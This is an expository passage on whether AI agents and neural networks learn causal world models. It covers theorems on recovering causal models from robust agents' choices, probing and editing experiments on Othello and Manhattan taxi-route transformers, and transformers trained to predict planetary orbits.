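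The first two theorems have rare exceptions. For instance, one variable may affect another's spread but not its average. If only the average matters to the decision, we can't learn anything about the first variable from the agent's choices.

### How a choice between two pills reveals a probability

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose a doctor treats stomach pain with one of two pills. Pill A works only if the patient's stomach acid is high, and pill B works only if it is low. The doctor cannot measure acid. The utility is 1 if the pain stops and 0 otherwise. A researcher wants to know whether a certain diet affects acid, but can only ask the doctor which pill to give.

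Suppose acid is high in 30% of patients when everyone follows the diet. If the researcher tells a perfect doctor that everyone is on the diet, the doctor chooses pill B, which works for 70% of them. The researcher learns from this choice only that the probability of high acid is below one half.

To find the number, the researcher describes a mixture. Everyone follows the diet, and for each patient a weighted coin decides whether to leave the acid alone, with probability *q*, or to force it high with a drug, with probability 1 − *q*. If *p* is the unknown probability of high acid on the diet, then

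P(pill A works) = *qp* + (1 − *q*)

P(pill B works) = *q*(1 − *p*)

When *q* is 1, pill B is better, and when *q* is 0, pill A is better. As the researcher lowers *q* from 1, the doctor switches pills at the point where the two probabilities are equal:

*q* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*)), so *p* = 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If the doctor switches at *q* = 0.714, then *p* = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The researcher then asks the same questions about patients who are not on the diet. If the doctor now switches at *q* = 0.833, the probability of high acid is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The diet lowers the probability from 40% to 30%, so the causal model needs an arrow from diet to acid. If the doctor had switched at the same point both times, there would be no arrow. Asking only which pill the doctor would choose with and without the diet would not have revealed the diet's effect on acid, because pill B is the better choice in both cases.

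The researcher has found a causal effect without measuring anyone's acid. The general proof repeats this step, first for the variables that directly affect the utility, then for their causes, and so on back through the model.

Real agents make mistakes. Suppose the doctor sometimes gives the pill that is less likely to work, but only if the two pills' chances of working differ by no more than a fixed limit.

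| Largest difference allowed | Where the doctor may switch (*q*) | Inferred probability of high acid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.30 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.64 to 0.79 | 0.22 to 0.36 |

Doubling the regret roughly doubles the range of error, as in Theorem 2. With a regret of 10 percentage points, the doctor could switch at *q* = 0.77 both with and without the diet, and the researcher would then miss the arrow.

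Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other, and a choice between two actions. The simulated agent picked at random whenever the worse action was within the regret limit. When the limit was 30% of the difference in average utility between the two actions, the method correctly identified which variable affected the other in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

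The program calculated the agents' best actions from the true model and then added mistakes, instead of using trained networks. The simulation therefore shows that the extraction method tolerates errors, but not that networks learn to be this robust. The method also requires putting a great many questions to the agent. Levine lists as an open problem how many would be needed if the agent's answers vary at random.

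### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 allows for an agent that relies on a large table of experimental results. The doctor could have a long list of mixtures with the right pill beside each one. The theorem shows that such a list, if complete, contains all the information in the causal model. Richens and Everitt call the policy and the model "informationally equivalent", and this is what they mean when they say that the agent has learned a causal model.

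That does not show that the agent has a world model inside it. Levine notes that the theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. In the pill example, the researcher, not the doctor, does the algebra. The doctor may never have thought about the probability of high acid on the diet, and might not be able to use the number if someone supplied it.

The number of possible interventions is still a practical reason to doubt that a robust agent could rely on a list. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or reverse it. Twenty such variables have 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, even before mixing interventions. An agent that handled all of them would almost certainly need a more compact way to produce its answers. A causal model is an obvious candidate, but researchers have to look inside a network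 to find out whether it has one.

More seriously, few real agents meet the theorem's conditions. The agent must do well under local interventions on *all* the environment's variables, and Richens and Everitt list the size of this set of interventions as a limitation. If the doctor is reliable only about the diet, not the mixtures, the researcher learns that pill B is best in both cases. This is consistent with the diet lowering acid, raising it or having no effect, as long as both probabilities stay below one half. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove how much.

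Success after a few real-world shifts is therefore weak evidence of a causal model, since some medical models that rely on non-causal signs have still performed well after such shifts. The theorem also doesn't cover some shifts, because they are not interventions on the environment's variables. For example, a clinic may start to admit only the sickest patients, which changes who appears in the data but not how the disease works.

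The agent also has to know which intervention is in force. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their result more general, because knowing the intervention makes the task easier. Any agent that does well without being told could do as well when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem covers it too. This is correct, but few agents may do well without being told. When a barometer's needle is low, the right storm forecast depends on whether someone has pushed it, so without other information, no single forecast is right in both cases. Most predictive networks receive only the equivalent of the needle reading, with no description of what has changed.

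The researcher has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the doctor dislikes pill A's side effects and values relief from it at only 0.8. Switching at *q* = 0.714 would then mean that acid is high in 38% of patients on the diet, not 30%. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, a researcher cannot infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behavior, because many pairs of goal and model lead to the same behavior.

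Despite these limits, the theorem restricts what training can guarantee. Richens and Everitt consider a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes, as a disease causes symptoms. To stay accurate under every intervention on the disease or the symptoms, the classifier needs information about which causes which. Patient records generally do not settle this, so training on them alone cannot guarantee accuracy under all these interventions without further assumptions. Data collected under the interventions can help, even without diagnoses. If an intervention on the disease changes how common the symptoms are, the disease must affect the symptoms.

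Richens and Everitt conclude that causal models are a necessary ingredient of "robust and general AI". Their proof supports this if "robust" means low regret across their whole set of interventions. It does not show that a network needs a causal model to be useful under the much smaller range of changes it will actually meet.

### Agents that act on their environment

Theorems 1 and 2 cover decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a weather forecast, but not actions that change it, such as a robot moving a box. Richens and Everitt expected that someone could extend the theorems to such actions, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They proved that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment even when their actions affect it. They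 also identified conditions under which a researcher can recover the whole model from one robust agent, then use it to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of intervening on its environment. The agent sees the complete state of an environment whose rules stay the same, and it receives goals of up to *n* steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

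The proof again relies on the agent switching its choice. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. A researcher offers it a choice between two goals for 100 pushes: have the door open at most *k* times, or have it open more than *k* times. A capable robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. It switches when *k* is near 70, and from that point the researcher can infer the probability that a push opens the door.

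If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, this comes to about 0.09 when goals have up to 101 steps and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it falls to about 0.009. So an agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

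Richens and colleagues proved, however, that if an agent pursues only goals that end with its next action, its policy puts no useful limits on these probabilities, even if it always makes the best choice. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would push the door rather than pull it if pushing had a 70% chance of success and pulling 20%, and it would do the same if the chances were 90% and 80%.

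In this case, the researcher recovers a table of what each action does in each state. The table covers only interventions that are the agent's own actions, and it need not show how the parts of the environment affect one another. For example, it might show that pushing a handle usually leads to an open door and a ringing bell, without showing whether the door's opening rings the bell.

The agent in these proofs has to do well on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that its *average* regret be low over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose at random sometimes. Averaging is closer to how developers measure real systems, which usually do well on most tasks and badly on some. The average error in the recovered probabilities then has two main parts, one that shrinks as the goals get longer and one that is proportional to the average regret. The result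 still depends on which goals are in the set, and Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test.

Nayebi also proved that even perfect performance on these goals does not generally settle counterfactual questions. Suppose that pushing a door works on half of all days, and so does pulling it. If pushing worked today, would pulling have worked too? It would if the door is stuck on the other days, but not if it opens inwards on some days and outwards on others. Each action has the same probability of working in both cases, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing which is true.

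### Agents that must work out what has changed

An agent that isn't told about a shift has to detect it from experience. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way to build such an agent. Its framework treats shifts as interventions on a causal model, and the agent tracks how likely each shift is and its best guess about the current state of the world.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* what any successful agent of this kind must store in memory, whatever its design. Suppose a program decides each morning whether to cancel a boat trip, and should cancel if a storm is more likely than not. It may be in a house where nobody touches the barometer, or in one where a child pushes the needle down every morning. When the needle is low, the program should cancel the trip in the first house but not in the second.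 A low reading does not show which house the program is in, so it has to remember something about earlier days, such as how often the needle was low.

Yamin and colleagues proved this in general. If two environments require different actions in what looks like the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach that situation with different memories in each. The closer the agent is to the best possible performance, the less its memories in the two environments can overlap.

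Unlike the theorems about policies, this result concerns something inside the agent, but it requires the agent to store very little. The program could store a single note that the needle is unreliable, with no record of pressure or of what causes storms. To show that the memory also contains a model of what each action does, Yamin and colleagues must further assume that it holds enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a range of extra goals that depend only on what happens next. From those estimates, a researcher can approximately reconstruct the probabilities of what follows each action. But this assumption is already close to the conclusion, since estimating an action's value for the goal "the door is open next" amounts to predicting how likely the action is to open the door.

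## Networks trained on Othello games and Manhattan taxi rides

The theorems about robust agents rely only on an agent's choices. Researchers developed much of the method for looking inside a network by studying networks trained on the board game Othello. Two later studies analyzed a single network trained on Manhattan taxi rides. One tested its outputs and the other examined its internals, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether it had learned the street map.

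### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The moves so far determine the position, but working it out takes some effort because one move can flip discs in several directions.

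In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only lists of square names, such as D3 and C5, with no information about the rules or the board. Its task was to predict the next square. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A copy trained without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, did almost as well (0.02%), so memorising games cannot explain the result.

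The researchers then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. The best probe, which had two layers, was wrong on 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong on about 26%. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong on at least 20% of squares in the trained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. These roles swap between black and white at every turn. A linear probe trained to read "mine", "theirs" or "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares.

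To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and Black is to move. Black may play in the empty square because that would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped discs along another line. The researchers changed the network's activity until the probe classified such a disc as the other colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included.

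| Edit | Average errors after the edit | Errors if the predictions had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable in a real game | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable in any game | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc by adding one direction to the activity | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc by adding one direction to the activity | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The last two rows come from Nanda and colleagues, who used a simpler method. The unreachable boards are the most informative because no collection of past games could contain them. The network must have a general way to compute the legal moves from a board.

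*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games and again found evidence that they had learned the board.

### How the network works out the board

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this network cannot, because it would need a layer for each move and has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. Instead, it has to work out each board from the whole move list in a few steps.

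Researchers proposed in 2024 that it does this with many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give an example from that work. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule covers only those squares, and when it is wrong, other rules have to outweigh it.

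Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically and found that short ones accurately described 913 of the 2,048 units in one of the later layers. They then switched off the units that responded to a particular pattern of discs, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. When squares near the centre were excluded, the probability of the move fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. The units therefore do what their rules describe, but the network can usually reach the same answer without them.

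In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found more structure in how the network stores the board. Earlier probes had used 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. The new probe uses one set of numbers for each square, another for each state, and a rule for combining them. It has just over half as many parameters and is still 99% accurate. Using it to edit the stored board caused almost no errors, even when the edits changed several squares at once.

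This is consistent with the local rules, because it concerns how the network stores the board, while the rules describe how the network computes it. In terms of Gareth Evans's imaginary language, the network stores the board like a speaker who learned names and predicates separately, but computes it more like someone using a phrasebook.

The network also uses more than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal. Even then, flipping a disc changed the predicted moves as it should, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 if the predictions had stayed the same. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network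 gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches 7.1% near the end, although its top choice is almost always legal.

### Testing a street map from the outside

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride was a list that gave the starting point and the destination, followed by turns in eight compass directions, such as north or southwest. They trained networks on three kinds of ride:

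- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million rides by the shortest route.
- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million rides by routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, to imitate traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million rides that wandered through the streets.

A street map is a small causal model, in which the taxi's current intersection and next turn determine which intersection it reaches next. The networks seemed to have learned the map, since nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal and 96% to 99% of the rides they produced were valid from start to finish.

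However, legal turns are weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all the columns are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Many street intersections also allow the same turns, so a network can confuse them without making an immediate mistake.

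The *compression test* therefore checks predictions further ahead. If two rides reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. The test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after both routes, counting a turn as accepted if the network gives it a probability of more than 1%. A perfect map would score 1. The shortest-path network scored 0.10, the noisy shortest-path network 0.05, and the random-walk network 0.50. A companion test checked whether the networks accepted different continuations when the situations differed. The random-walk network found essentially all the continuations that were legal in one situation but not the other, while the other two networks found 20% and 24%.

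Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's rides. Their program kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when it had no other way to draw a ride. The random-walk network's map still contained streets in impossible directions, including one labelled northwest that ran east. For comparison, they drew a map from valid rides with turns changed at random, at the same error rate as the network's. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in following a sound map.

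Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, while keeping the destination reachable. Each detour is an intervention on the turn. The table gives the percentage of valid rides.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
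| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The shortest-path training rides had about 38 turns on average. If the test rides were about as long, roughly 68% of them would have had no detour at a 1% chance per turn. The network completed 66%, so one detour was usually enough to keep it from completing a ride. The random-walk network was far more robust. It completed 74% of rides even at a 75% chance per turn when the detours were random legal turns instead of its lowest-ranked ones.

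The kind of training data probably explains much of this difference. On a shortest path, the destination largely determines each turn, so the data rarely show what happens after a bad turn. Random walks include many such turns. Othello fits the same pattern, since Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, so the kind of game may not be the only reason it failed.

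### Opening the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and found an accurate map. Two of them had earlier proposed the three tiers of understanding.

The researchers first looked for the taxi's position in the network's activity, which at each layer is a list of 1,600 numbers after each turn. They averaged these lists over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them one direction in the activity for each intersection. They then took the taxi's position to be the intersection whose direction best matched the current activity. In layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

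They then tested whether the network uses this position, with an edit they call teleportation. Suppose a taxi is one block south of its destination and should go north. A taxi one block west of the destination should go east. The researchers subtracted the direction representing the southern intersection from the network's activity and added the one representing the western intersection. If the network uses the position, its next turn should change from north to east.

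The edit worked in at least one situation for 99.3% of the testable intersections, though this is a generous measure. It worked in more than half of the situations for 94.0% of intersections, and in all of them for 65.8%. In a separate set of 200 situations, the edit succeeded 93% of the time. The network never chose the new turn without an edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

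A map shows how intersections connect, as well as which ones exist. To test whether the network represents these connections, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection into otherwise averaged activity, gave the network a turn, and observed which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The researchers also trained probes to read the next intersection from the network's activity on ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of their training.

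The network also tracks the direction of the destination, using a signal that Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set this signal to a chosen direction, the taxi's path over the next 12 turns typically ended up within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed the signal, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random part of the network's activity of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore uses different information to determine which turns are legal and which lead towards the destination.

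### How a network with a good map makes illegal turns

The failures come mostly from the way the network stores positions. A list of 1,600 numbers has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and the network needs more than 4,500. It doesn't use even that space fully, since 90% of the variation among the intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions. Many directions therefore overlap, which is called *superposition*. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal for one also registers on the other at about 0.67 of its strength.

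Suppose the network marks the taxi's true intersection with a strength of 400, and unrelated activity adds 60 to the reading for its nearest neighbour. The neighbour then reads

0.67 × 400 + 60 = 328

and the true intersection still wins with 400. If the true signal weakens to 150, the neighbour reads

0.67 × 150 + 60 = 160

and the network acts as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection.

Most of these mistakes do no harm, because the network usually confuses intersections that have the same legal turns, which tend to have similar directions. It can then recover, because it works out the current position partly from its record of recent ones. After the researchers erased the recorded positions from earlier in the ride, they could read the current one correctly only 15% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

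The harmful mistakes happen mainly when a taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. Training rides rarely include this situation because they typically start about nine turns from the destination. The rides used to rebuild the map typically started 32 turns away. In rides of that kind, only 5.4% of positions came after at least 60 turns with at least 20 still to go, but those positions accounted for 57% of the departures from the map. Repeated detours also put taxis in this situation.

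Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the network's activity just before illegal turns. They removed the interference from other intersections without changing the signal for the true one. This reduced the total probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on how the failure arose. In the detour test, random edits of the same size reduced it by at most 9%.

They also strengthened the true position after every turn and repeated the outside tests.

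| Test | Original network | True position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with only legal turns | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with a 75% chance of detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The 63.1% comes from their own run of the detour test, in which Vafa and colleagues had found 51%.

These repairs show that the rest of the network can use the map when the position is clear. To make them, however, the researchers had to know where the taxi was, and the network did not have this information in a reliable form. Even with this help, more than a quarter of the detour rides failed. Some failures do not involve illegal turns. In a larger run without the repair, 10.7% of rides ended with the taxi stopping in the wrong place.

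The network's low scores on the compression test came largely from the network getting lost later in the ride, rather than from failing to recognise that two routes end at the same place. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network's activity showed the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. But the test samples 30 continuations, and a pair fails if even one turn in any of them falls below the 1% threshold. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

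The same explanation weakens the comparison with randomly altered rides, which assumed that a network with an accurate map would make errors at random. Errors caused by a weak position signal are concentrated on long, difficult rides, so they could produce a strange reconstructed map even if the network's internal map is accurate.

### Having a map and using it

The random-walk network's failures under intervention did not show that it lacked a map. The two networks trained on shortest paths, which had failed almost every ride with frequent detours, do seem to have lacked one. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to these networks, they could read the position at least 90% of the time for only 12.7% of intersections in one network and 17.1% in the other, and teleportation rarely worked. The internal results therefore don't show that outside tests are generally misleading.

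The amount of training does not easily explain the difference. The noisy shortest-path network was the same size as the random-walk network and processed nearly twice as much data in total, although this included repeated passes through a smaller set of rides.

A better map also does not always mean better driving. A smaller network trained for longer on the same random walks completed 77.5% of the detour rides, compared with 63.1% for the large one. The smaller network's intersections were equally readable, and teleportation worked slightly less often in it. It seems to do better because it loses track of its position less often.

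The two studies also define success differently. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every possible route. The random-walk network fails this test, regardless of its internal structure. Beckmann and colleagues test whether the network contains a structure that matches the streets and whether it uses that structure. It does both, so both studies can be right.

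Whether the network understands the street map depends on how much understanding has to include. One can compare the network to a driver who has an accurate map but sometimes gets lost by mistaking one corner for another. The network's knowledge is also connected in the way that theoretical knowledge requires, since changing only the position changes which turns it makes across thousands of intersections.

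However, theoretical knowledge is supposed to lead to correct predictions in many different situations, and this map fails to do so in some. On long rides, the random-walk network sometimes needs a researcher to tell it where it is, so it does not fully meet Freeborn's condition that a system work out its answers for itself. It seems fairest to say that the network, like a driver who often gets lost far from home, understands the layout of the city but is not good at navigating it. Woodward's idea that a relation can hold over a limited range of interventions applies here, because the network's predictions hold up well when up to half of its turns are forced, and much less well beyond that.

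A wrong turn can come from a bad map or from misreading a good one. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants directions, but it matters to a developer because the remedies differ. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more rides that are long and still far from the destination, which might help a network that misreads its map keep track of its position. A network without a map would have to learn the streets first.

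Neither study tried another important kind of intervention, changing the environment itself. Every detour was a legal turn on an unchanged map. A person who learns that a bridge is closed can work out which routes no longer work, but these networks had no input that could represent a closure. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the networks model what each turn does in a fixed city, much like the tables of actions and results that a researcher can recover from an agent that pursues many goals. It does not show what they would predict if the city changed.

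### The limits of internal edits

The case for the map depends heavily on internal edits, which can put a network into states it never enters by itself. In the smaller random-walk network, the teleportation edit was slightly larger than the activity it changed. Training doesn't prepare a network for such a change, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. The controls partly answer this objection, because the directions of random intersections succeeded only 8% of the time and would have succeeded more often if any large disturbance could produce the correct turn.

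Beckmann and colleagues tracked a small random-walk network during training and repeated the street test, in which they insert activity representing an intersection and a turn. Over the later part of training, the network's top-five score on the test fell from 59% to 32%, even though the accuracy of probes reading the street connections rose from 72% to 83%. The researchers suspect that the inserted activity became less like what the network normally uses, because it supplied only one earlier position instead of several. They now treat success on the test as good evidence that a network has learned the streets, and failure as inconclusive.

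Later layers of a network may also undo an edit. When Li and colleagues flipped the colour of an Othello disc in one layer's representation of the board, the next layer could restore the original colour from information the edit had not reached. Repeating the edit in five layers worked best. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. A researcher who edited only one layer might wrongly conclude that the network did not use its representation of the board.

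Sometimes a network does not use the information that a probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a probe can read the board even from a single-layer Othello network, but editing the board representation in such shallow networks has little effect. In the shortest-path taxi network, trained probes read the position correctly 92% of the time, but edits along the probes' directions produced the intended turn in only about a fifth of cases. The simpler averaged directions read the position much less accurately but worked better for editing.

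Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, studied when such edits work. They trained the same type of network on ordinary Othello and on three simpler versions of the game. In one version, trapped discs never change colour, so the colour of a disc depends only on its square. Probes could read the board well in every network, but each simplification made edits less effective. Brodjian and colleagues argue that training favours compressing the game's history into a board only if doing so helps the network predict the next move, and that it helps less when the rules are simpler.

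They also trained networks on a world of two moving discs, seen as a strip of light and dark points. Probes could recover the discs' positions from the networks' internal activity, but editing that activity along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the predicted picture. The researchers then trained a separate program to translate disc positions into internal activity, and overwrote one layer with its output. This did move the discs, so the network could be controlled through their positions even though the first kind of edit had failed.

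The network seems to build up its prediction as a partly drawn version of the next picture. The second kind of edit worked, unexpectedly, because the program had learned to imitate that drawing. A successful edit can therefore show that setting a quantity changes a network's predictions correctly, even if the network does not store the quantity in that form.

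## Networks trained on planetary orbits

An Othello board or a street map has one obvious correct description, but a planet's orbit has two. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the shape of the orbit, and in 1687 Isaac Newton described the force that produces it. A network could use either description to predict where a planet will go next. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only if something disturbs the planet or its star.

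### Two ways to predict one orbit

Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse, with the sun at a point inside it called a focus. The semi-major axis, *a*, is half the ellipse's longest diameter. The eccentricity, *e*, measures how stretched the ellipse is, from 0 for a circle to almost 1 for a long, thin ellipse. Kepler also worked out how a planet's speed varies along its path. Anyone who has watched a planet for long enough can therefore fit an ellipse to its past positions and predict its future ones.

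Newton's description starts from the star, which pulls the planet towards it with an acceleration of *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the star's mass, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If Δ*t* is a short interval of time, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. Repeating the calculation traces Kepler's ellipse.

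The two methods predict an undisturbed orbit equally well. Newton's explanation is deeper in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it still holds if the star's mass changes. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that the same formulas apply to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits well also learns Newton's mechanics. They generated 10 million sequences, each from an imaginary solar system with one to ten planets and a star 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. Each sequence contained 1,000 positions, recorded either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network, which received no masses, speeds or forces, predicted the next bin much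 as a language model predicts the next word.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, the network's average squared error was less than a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

However, little in the training data required the network to learn more than ellipses. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, so every planet in the data stayed on its ellipse.

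To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues looked at its *inductive bias*, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow many. Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows:

1. Describe each moment of an orbit by its Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up a new quantity by adding these numbers together with random weights, and calculate it for 100 examples.
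3. Train a copy of the network a little further on those 100 examples, a step called fine-tuning.
4. Have the copy predict the quantity for orbits it has not been fine-tuned on.
5. Repeat this with 100 made-up quantities, and check whether moments with similar states receive similar predictions.

The network did not extrapolate like a simple model that receives the Newtonian state directly, as it would have if it relied on that state. It often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed even when the states were very similar.

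The researchers then tried a quantity that physicists care about, the force on the planet. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The true law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses. For five random samples of the predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including these:

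- cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
- sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)
- cos(cos(e^*m*₂))

Two of the laws do not even contain the distance. The same search found the correct law all five times when the researchers applied it to the predictions of a simple model that had received the true state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test orbits, and a formula search always returns some formula. The results seem better evidence that the predictions follow no stable law than that the network contains five laws.

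Missing information about the masses does not explain all of the network's failures. The simple model received the masses and the network did not, which may have made the comparison unfair. The force depends on a planet's mass, but the planet's path reveals almost nothing about that mass when the star is far heavier. For our solar system, however, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest one in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose movements around each other reveal both masses. In that experiment, the formula search gave *m*₁/e^*r*, which is also wrong.

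A stronger objection is that the probe may miss useful things a network has learned. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to a transformer trained on Othello. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating different routes to the same board alike, about the same as a network with no training on the game (0.71). It was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 to the untrained network's 0.84. But when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to identify which player had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

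Researchers had already edited the internal activity of a similar Othello network and found that it uses an internal representation of the board to choose its moves. A low score on the probe therefore shows that a network does not rely on a world model when it learns a new task from a few examples, but the network may still have one. The Othello network tested with the probe tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, the only feature of a board that its original training had rewarded directly.

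### How design choices change what a network learns

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the orbit network, starting with how it represents the bins. Before training, the network assigns each bin a random list of 768 numbers. The lists for two neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

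After training, Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from these lists with a linear probe, which reached an R² of about 0.86. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun, so the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of space cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute gravity.

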